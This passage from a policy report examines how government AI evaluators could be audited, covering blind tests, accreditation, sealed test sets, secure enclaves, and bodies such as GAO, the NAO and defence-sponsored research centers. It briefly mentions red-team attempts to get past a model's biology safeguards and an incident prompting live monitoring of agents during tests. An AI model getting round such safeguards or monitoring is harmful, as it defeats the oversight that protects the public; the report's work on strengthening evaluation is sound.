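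That is far too many full evaluations. By the earlier estimate, the US center's $10 million would pay for about 11 a year, so the blind test would occupy it for more than five years. Copying Houston's 5 per cent would take even longer, because an evaluator that completes 20 evaluations a year would receive one blind case a year and need 29 years to collect 29 faults.

The cases therefore have to be smaller. An organiser could plant errors in 29 old logs, mix them with 29 clean ones, and see whether the evaluator's reviewers find the errors within a week. It could also set many short safeguard tests, each lasting a few hours. Neither would measure the evaluator's whole process, so testing the evaluator with a complete fake model once a year would still be a useful drill, though it could never produce a reliable percentage.

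The drill would need help from a company, because the evaluator knows who normally sends it models and would be suspicious of anyone else. Testers might recognise AuditBench's models, which are public, so the organiser would do better to make new ones. At least one senior person at the evaluator would have to know about the drill, to stop anyone from warning ministers about an invented danger.

Even a very good blind test measures only an evaluator's skill at finding faults, not its willingness to report them under pressure. A fake model has no launch date and no chief executive who might lobby a minister, so an evaluator could catch every planted fault and still soften its report on a real model. The organiser also cannot plant a danger that nobody has thought of.

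### Accreditation

Accreditation is a check on how a laboratory works from day to day. The usual standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, which requires impartiality, confidentiality, competent staff, suitable methods, good records and a way to correct mistakes. A laboratory first states which tests it wants accredited and writes down its procedures. Assessors from an accreditation body then visit, read the records, question the staff and watch them work. The laboratory fixes the problems they find, and the assessors return periodically.

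The Houston Forensic Science Center holds this accreditation. Its 86-page *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) includes sections on who may change a procedure, how to keep records and what to do about risks. Much of this would help an AI evaluator. If an assessor had asked AISI in early 2026 who watches its agents during a test, AISI might have introduced live monitoring before the July incident.

Accreditation is good at finding missing procedures, untrained staff and poor records, but much worse at finding wrong answers, since a laboratory can follow every procedure and still misjudge a model. It also cannot establish which risks an evaluator should study. Accredited crime laboratories must take proficiency tests, but analysts usually know when they are taking one. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors, both missed findings and false ones, on blind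 samples than on declared tests.

The standard also expects a laboratory to show that its methods work, but AI tests can become obsolete within months. An evaluator could reasonably seek accreditation first for the parts of its work that change slowly: how it identifies a model version, stores logs, controls access and corrects a published report. It could later add its procedure for designing and checking tests, so that it would not need fresh approval for each new one. It should say clearly what the accreditation covers. Otherwise a company could advertise that an "accredited" laboratory had tested its model, and many customers would take that to mean the model was safe.

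### Checking secret work

All these methods are harder to use when the test is classified or the model is a trade secret. The simplest solution is to use reviewers with security clearances, who can read the raw logs and question the testers. This is probably the only thorough way to recheck a test involving biological or nuclear weapons. But the government decides who gets a clearance, and cleared reviewers who disagree with a result may be unable to explain why in public.

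Reviewers could still publish numbers. For example, they could state that they examined 14 evaluations, thought that two overstated the evidence, and were refused one set of logs. This would give an attacker no useful information. The evaluator should agree to the form of this public summary before the review starts, so that nobody can withdraw it because the numbers are embarrassing.

**Sealed test sets** would let the public check some of the work later. Before testing, the evaluator would publish a digital fingerprint of the file containing its questions, answers and scoring rules. It would release the file once developers had nothing to gain from seeing the questions, and anyone could then check it against the fingerprint. The evaluator should publicly number every set when it seals it, because otherwise it could seal five and open only the most flattering. Some sets, such as those containing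 workable weapons instructions, could never be opened. In the rest, outsiders might find a bad question a year after people started using the model, which would be too late to affect its release but could still improve the next test.

Software can allow some checks straight away. OpenMined, the non-profit working with the US center, develops PySyft, which ExecutiveGov describes as a way for researchers to analyse non-public information without seeing it. Typically, the owner keeps the real data on its own computers and gives an outside researcher dummy data with the same layout. The researcher uses the dummy data to write the analysis code, the owner inspects the code and runs it on the real data, and the researcher receives only the result.

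An auditor could use this software to recount the successes in a classified test and compare the total with the evaluator's report. It is much less useful for finding out why a run failed, because that usually means reading the log, which the software prevents. The data's owner can also refuse to run an analysis it finds awkward. It has good reason to refuse some, because an outsider who asks enough narrow questions may be able to work out some of the hidden data from the answers.

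A related method protects both sides during the test. The company loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither can look inside. Only the results they agreed to share come out. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that OpenMined had tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but so far only on small systems that the public does not use. A frontier model working for 15 hours with dozens of tools on a simulated network would be much harder to fit inside an enclave.

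The US center's agreement with OpenMined is also for research, not a working audit system. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists informing voluntary standards among the agreement's aims but does not mention letting outsiders check the center's own results. The center could try that first on an old evaluation that contains no national secrets. It would give an outside team dummy logs to prepare a recount with, then run that recount on the real logs.

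## Who could audit a government evaluator

An outside auditor has to read the evaluator's logs, repeat its tests and plant the blind cases. Ideally, this auditor would have access to both classified tests and company secrets, have the technical skill to find mistakes, not answer to the officials who control the evaluator, have funding those officials could not cut, and be free to publish its findings. None of the existing bodies or main proposals meets all five conditions.

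Public auditors' legal rights normally cover the government's own records, but the model belongs to a company. An auditor could read the logs of a test that AISI or the US center ran, but would need the company's cooperation to run the test again. Testing agreements should therefore give the auditor the same access to the tested version of the model as the evaluator had.

### Congress, its auditors and the inspector general

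Congressional committees have the broadest powers. They can subpoena documents and witnesses, the intelligence committees can see classified work, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. But the majority party controls most subpoenas and rarely wants to embarrass a president of its own party. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, so the committees will have more reason to press the administration. But they will have few specialists, because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

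So far Congress has asked about the center's money and conduct, but no committee appears to have rechecked any of its test results. In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House science committee questioned how NIST planned to award money for AI safety research. In August 2026, lawmakers asked why the center had stopped publishing reports.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, would be better at that. Its head serves a single 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president alone. GAO can inspect an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses, unless the records concern activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. That exception is more likely to cover the NSA's classified benchmark than the center's tests. GAO's funding is less secure than its leadership. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its budget almost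 in half, though the cut did not become law.

GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019 and tracks federal AI policy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 AI-related requirements that applied across government or affected it broadly. But listing requirements takes different skills from rechecking a hacking test, and GAO does not appear to have reviewed the center's evaluations.

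The Commerce Department's inspector general can examine every programme in the department, including the center. The office's *FY 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026) describes it as independent but under the Secretary's "general supervision". The law prevents the Secretary from blocking an audit. But the president can dismiss an inspector general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen across the government on one night in January 2025. The budget request for fiscal 2027 would also cut the office's direct funding from $48 million to $38 million, and its audit and evaluation posts from 112 to 92.

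The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General does not appear to have reviewed the center either. Its *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) includes NIST's manufacturing awards and semiconductor payments but not the center, though it allows for later additions. In early November 2026, none of the 12 latest items on the office's website, starting with its *FY 2026 Audit of the Department's Compliance with Geospatial Data Act Requirements*, concerned the center.

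#### A review of another NIST programme

The inspector general examined a different technical programme at NIST, the National Vulnerability Database, which gives some idea of how a review of the center might go. The database is a public catalogue of software flaws. NIST's contractors add details to each entry, including a severity score. The backlog of entries awaiting this work grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

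In *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that NIST had no strategic plan for the database. Its investigators read contracts, attended a demonstration of the analysts' work and checked 226 flaws that attackers were known to be using. NIST had taken longer than one weekday, the investigators' own standard, to process 34 per cent of these flaws.

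They also tested how consistent the severity scores were. Three of the office's cyber security specialists divided a random sample so that two of them scored each flaw independently. Their detailed ratings were identical for only 8 of 69 flaws, or 12 per cent. Each rating combines eight choices, so two people who agreed on each choice 77 per cent of the time would agree on all eight only about 12 per cent of the time, if the choices were independent. The experiment showed that scoring depends on judgement, but not that NIST's scores were wrong. It did not compare the specialists with NIST's own analysts, who NIST says receive months of training and double-check every score.

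NIST accepted all six recommendations and announced changes in line with them before the final report came out. So the inspector general can investigate a technical programme and get results. But the work took about 11 months, and the best findings concerned planning, delays and duplicated effort. The office would need to borrow specialists to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a toxin.

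#### Requests for records

Anyone can request the center's records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the center refuses. The act exempts classified records, trade secrets and many internal drafts, so a requester is more likely to get contracts and emails about meetings than test logs. Those contracts and emails could still reveal political pressure, but there is no public sign that a request has produced test records.

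### Parliament and the National Audit Office

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) examines public spending for Parliament and is independent of the government, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). The law supports this claim to independence, since the head of the NAO is an officer of the House of Commons with a single ten-year term and Parliament approves the NAO's budget. The NAO has a right to see government documents, and it already audits the intelligence agencies' accounts, so it has experience handling secrets.

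The National Audit Office may examine whether the government gets value for money but may not question the merits of a policy, so it could not ask whether Britain should test AI models. It could reasonably ask whether AISI's £66 million a year buys reliable tests.

The National Audit Office (NAO) does not appear to have audited AISI's model tests. Its *Science and innovation* page lists a financial audit of AISI's parent department, published on 16 July 2026. Such an audit would show whether the department accounted for its money properly, but not whether a practice network was set up correctly. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) concentrates on the use of AI in public services. The NAO would probably need outside help to recheck a frontier model test.

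Select committees, the groups of MPs that examine each department, can call for witnesses and papers, but ministers have a lot of control over which officials appear and what they may say. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned that AISI had been unable to get access to some unreleased models, and wanted the government to name the developers that had refused. This was useful scrutiny of AISI's access, but the committee did not check AISI's results. The Intelligence and Security Committee can see classified material, though the prime minister can keep parts of its reports from the public.

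British freedom of information law has exemptions similar to those in American law. The Information Commissioner, an independent official, can order a department to release records it has wrongly withheld, so a requester does not have to start in court. In Britain too, there is no public sign that anyone has obtained the full records of a test.

METR's planned review of AISI's July 2026 incident would be closer to a technical audit. METR has the necessary skill, but AISI chose it and would agree the scope with it. The NAO or a select committee should choose the reviewer and agree the scope instead, so that AISI cannot limit the questions.

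### Research centers that the defence department sponsors

Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists is the main American plan to check the government's own testing. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to assess the standards behind Executive Order 14409. Liu suggests MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and have worked with the agencies responsible for the benchmark. They would also act as intermediaries between developers and the government when the government assesses models, but cleared federal officials would make the final decision.

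Liu argues that these centers have no stake in the outcome because their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. This is a good answer to concerns about commercial bias, but it does not make the centers independent of the government.

The defence department sponsors all four centers and normally reviews each one at least every five years before renewing its agreement. The NSA directly sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so if that center found the NSA's benchmark to be poor, it would have to say so to its own sponsor. MITRE has a further tie because it maintains the public list of software flaws for CISA, which helps design the benchmark.

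The centers could still do useful work. An engineer at Lincoln Laboratory could find a broken task, and the NSA would probably want to fix it. The sponsorship becomes a problem when a finding would embarrass the sponsor, such as evidence that the director had set the threshold to include a particular company's model.

Liu compares the plan to FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them. But an auditor of the NSA's benchmark would have to decide whether the benchmark itself is any good, while FedRAMP assessors normally only check companies' products against the government's standards.

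It would be better for each center to check a department that does not sponsor it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department. That FFRDC, if created, could check the NSA's benchmark, while a laboratory with a different sponsor checked the US center. Both should send their findings to Congress and the agency at the same time, so that neither sponsor could suppress them.

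### Proposals to audit the companies

Under the other main proposals, auditors would examine AI companies. These auditors could reveal a government mistake by testing the same model, but they would not have been asked to look for one.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies and assign an auditor to each job. A company could not choose a lenient auditor or threaten to hire someone else after a harsh report. However, the fee would be optional, so a company that disliked its results might leave.

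The clearinghouse would also oversee auditors on behalf of the federal government. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Their plan would protect an auditor from its client better than it would protect the clearinghouse from the White House. Congress could extend the plan to the government by paying the clearinghouse to assign auditors to a few of the US center's evaluations each year.

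The draft Great American AI Act would move the US center out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and would have it license private "independent verification organisations" to audit models. Transformer reports that frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

If the center licensed private auditors, it would be less their competitor and more their supervisor. That might improve the auditors' work, but it would make them a worse check on the center, because a firm that publicly contradicted one of the center's findings might worry about renewing its license. A different body should issue the licenses, or an independent panel should hear appeals against the center's decisions.

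Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants outside evaluators to work inside the AI laboratories. They would read logs, follow internal discussions and talk to executives, and the government could ask them to investigate incidents. He argues that private organisations such as METR have the necessary skills and already know the companies' staff. He also argues that these organisations would survive a dispute between departments over who runs AI policy, whereas a team inside the losing department might not. He thinks putting government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive.

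These evaluators might notice a dangerous training decision months before a government test. But they would see only the company's work and not the government's classified tests, and they would do little beyond what the government asked. In Leicht's quickest version, a White House official could phone a company and ask it to admit the evaluators. An evaluator in that position might hesitate to announce that the US center had missed something. The evaluator would be a better check if its agreement guaranteed the right to publish any serious disagreement, after removing details that would help an attacker.

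### When a company's auditor disagrees with the government

Company audits may soon become more common. Leicht reports that a few states, including California, have adopted schemes for independent verification organisations. The signatories of the September 2026 White House accord are due to have outside auditors too. Even without authority over the US center, any of these auditors could expose one of its mistakes by testing the same model and getting a different result.

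Suppose the center reports that its testers failed to get past a model's biology safeguards in 40 attempts. A month later, the company's auditor gets past them in 6 of 40. If the safeguards were equally strong both times and the testers equally skilled, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. The company may have changed the safeguards, the auditor may have used better prompts, or the center's software may have failed. The auditor and the center could compare versions and logs to find out which happened.

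An audit of a government evaluator only helps the public if the auditor can publish it. An auditor who works for the company that developed the model has little reason to publish a finding that makes the model look more dangerous. The company would readily release an audit showing that the government had been too harsh, but would probably keep quiet about one showing that it had been too lenient, which is usually the more dangerous mistake.

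A state law could fix this by requiring a company to publish a summary of each audit or send it to the state's attorney general, who does not work for the president. But Transformer reports that a draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. If Congress overrode state audit laws and also let the center license the remaining auditors, Congress would remove some of the bodies most able to contradict the center.

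### What inspectors found in financial audits

Auditors also make mistakes, and American accounting has a precedent for checking them. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies pay most of the compulsory fees that fund the board, so an unhappy company cannot withhold its share. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

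The board's inspectors choose some finished audits and read the working papers to judge whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. They found that it did not in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest firms, the figures were 26 and 20 per cent.

These figures do not mean that nearly half of all company accounts are wrong, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, and an opinion with too little evidence behind it can still be correct. But trained accountants with detailed standards often fail to collect enough evidence, so an inspector would probably find similar problems in AI testing, where the methods are much newer.

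A public auditor could sample the US center's work in the same way. If the center completed 20 evaluations in a year and four contained a serious error, an auditor who picked five at random would have a 72 per cent chance of including at least one of the four. Picking ten would raise the chance to 96 per cent. The auditor would still have to recognise the error.

The accounting board's inspections have also gone wrong. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former employees of the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then revised some of the working papers for those audits. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. An auditor of AI evaluations should therefore keep secret which evaluations it will examine until the evaluator has sealed its logs, and limit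 how soon its own staff can go to work for the evaluator.

The board is also vulnerable to politics. A compulsory fee protects an auditor from the companies it inspects much better than from the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board and transferred its work to the commission, but the Senate did not keep that provision.

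### Foreign and European reviewers

A foreign institute avoids some of these domestic pressures. Britain's AISI already tests American models and has the skill to recognise a bad test, and the US government cannot dismiss its staff or cut its budget. However, British ministers want good relations with Washington, and British intelligence agencies depend heavily on American ones. If either AISI or the US center found an error by the other, it would probably raise it privately first.

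Joint reports can make disagreement harder to see. If AISI and the US center had disagreed while drafting their assessment of Kimi K3, readers might not know. Readers would learn more if each institute sealed its own results first, and the two then published both sets and explained the differences together.

As with other rechecks, open models are the easiest place to start. NIST lists two other Chinese open models that the center evaluated in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. AISI could repeat either evaluation without seeing any American secrets, but this would not show whether the center was more lenient with American companies.

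The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office and can send it a formal alert if a model appears to pose a systemic risk. The Commission can then evaluate the model. The panel cannot demand logs from AISI or the US center, but its alert might contradict what they had reported. The panel is a better check on those two bodies than on the Commission, which appoints its members.

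### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are judgements based on each body's powers and record, or on the text of each proposal. "Secrets" covers classified tests and confidential company information.

| Candidate | Whose work it examines | Secrets | Technical skill | Independence from the executive | Secure funding | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Government and companies | Strong with a subpoena | Weak | Strong if the other party controls the chamber | Strong | Strong |
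| GAO | Government | Good, but weaker for intelligence | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Good, except for secrets |
| Commerce inspector general | Government | Good within Commerce | Moderate | Partial | Weak at present | Good, except for secrets |
| Information requests | Government | Weak | Depends on the requester | Strong | Depends on the requester | Strong |
| NAO | Government | Good | Moderate | Strong | Good | Good, except for secrets |
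| UK select committees | Government and companies | Weak, except for the intelligence committee | Weak | Good | Strong | Good |
| Defence-sponsored FFRDCs | Government standards and companies' models | Strong | Strong | Weak | Good while the sponsor is satisfied | Weak |
| Clearinghouse auditors | Companies | Depends on the audit terms | Potentially strong | Partial | Weak if fees are optional | Unsettled |
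| Licensed verification organisations | Companies | Depends on the audit terms | Potentially strong | Weak if the US center licenses them | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies | Strong for company secrets | Strong | Partial | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Foreign institute | Companies' models | Partial | Strong | Strong at home, but subject to diplomacy | Depends on its own government | Partial |
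| EU scientific panel | Companies' models | Partial, through the Commission | Potentially strong | Strong towards London and Washington | Good | Partial |

GAO and the NAO are the best candidates to lead an audit because their main weakness, a lack of specialists in AI and weapons, is the easiest to fix. Either could borrow specialists, but Congress or Parliament would find it much harder to make a defence department's laboratory independent of the department.

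The cost would be small. Suppose GAO reviewed five of the center's evaluations a year, and each review took three specialists eight weeks. That is 120 weeks of work, or about 2.7 full-time posts at 44 working weeks a year. At $300,000 a post, that comes to about $820,000, or 8 per cent of the center's $10 million appropriation. The same reviews would cost less than 1 per cent of AISI's budget. Travel, secure rooms and repeated tests would add to these figures.

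Congress should fund GAO's audits directly. If the money came from the center's budget, each audit would mean fewer evaluations, and the center would have a reason to keep the audits short.

### Who checks the checker

Every auditor could need its own auditor, and so on without end. This problem came up in practice in 2026, when NIST claimed that the inspector general's review of its vulnerability database had not followed professional standards. The inspector general's office disagreed and pointed out that outside reviewers periodically examine its quality controls.

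Other public auditors also have their work reviewed by outsiders. The National Audit Office's *NAO Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026) includes the results of outside reviews of its own work. Foreign audit offices have reviewed GAO, and Canada's led one review in 2005. Leicht accepts that the embedded evaluators he proposes would need government oversight. He calls this an open problem, though he thinks overseeing evaluators is somewhat easier than overseeing the training of frontier models.

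Audit bodies can check one another, so there is no need for an endless line of auditors. An audit office in one country can review an office in another, and later have its own work reviewed by a third. None of them has to be perfect, but the arrangement is much weaker if one person can silence them all.

Suppose an evaluator wrongly reports that a dangerous model is harmless, and each outside checker has a 60 per cent chance of finding the mistake. The checkers could form a chain, each auditing the one before, with all their findings going through a minister who releases embarrassing news half the time. Or they could work separately, each with its own 50 per cent chance of being able to publish.

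| Number of checkers | Chance the public learns of the mistake from a chain | Chance from separate bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 42% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 66% |
| 4 | 49% | 76% |

A longer chain makes it more likely that somebody finds a mistake, but the public will hear about at most half of these mistakes because the minister always has the final say. Adding separate bodies keeps raising the chance that at least one finds the mistake and publishes it.

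The percentages are invented, and real checkers are less independent than in this example. They may hire from the same companies, use the same contractor's questions or overlook the same danger. If all four bodies overlooked the same 20 per cent of mistakes, their combined figure would fall from 76 to 61 per cent. A fifth body that used the same tests would help much less than one that wrote its own.

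Having several evaluators publish results can also cause confusion. A company will quote whichever result it likes best, and an evaluator with poor methods may contradict a good one. Readers can judge a disagreement more easily if both evaluators publish the details of their tests. If they disagree about a serious danger, they should then run the disputed test together.

The most secret tests need a different arrangement, because ten organisations should not hold working instructions for a nuclear or biological weapon just to check one another's results. A few reviewers with security clearances could check those tests and report to both the agency and the intelligence committees in Congress or Parliament. The public would have to trust more people than it does for an ordinary test, but some of those people would not work for the government whose test they were checking.
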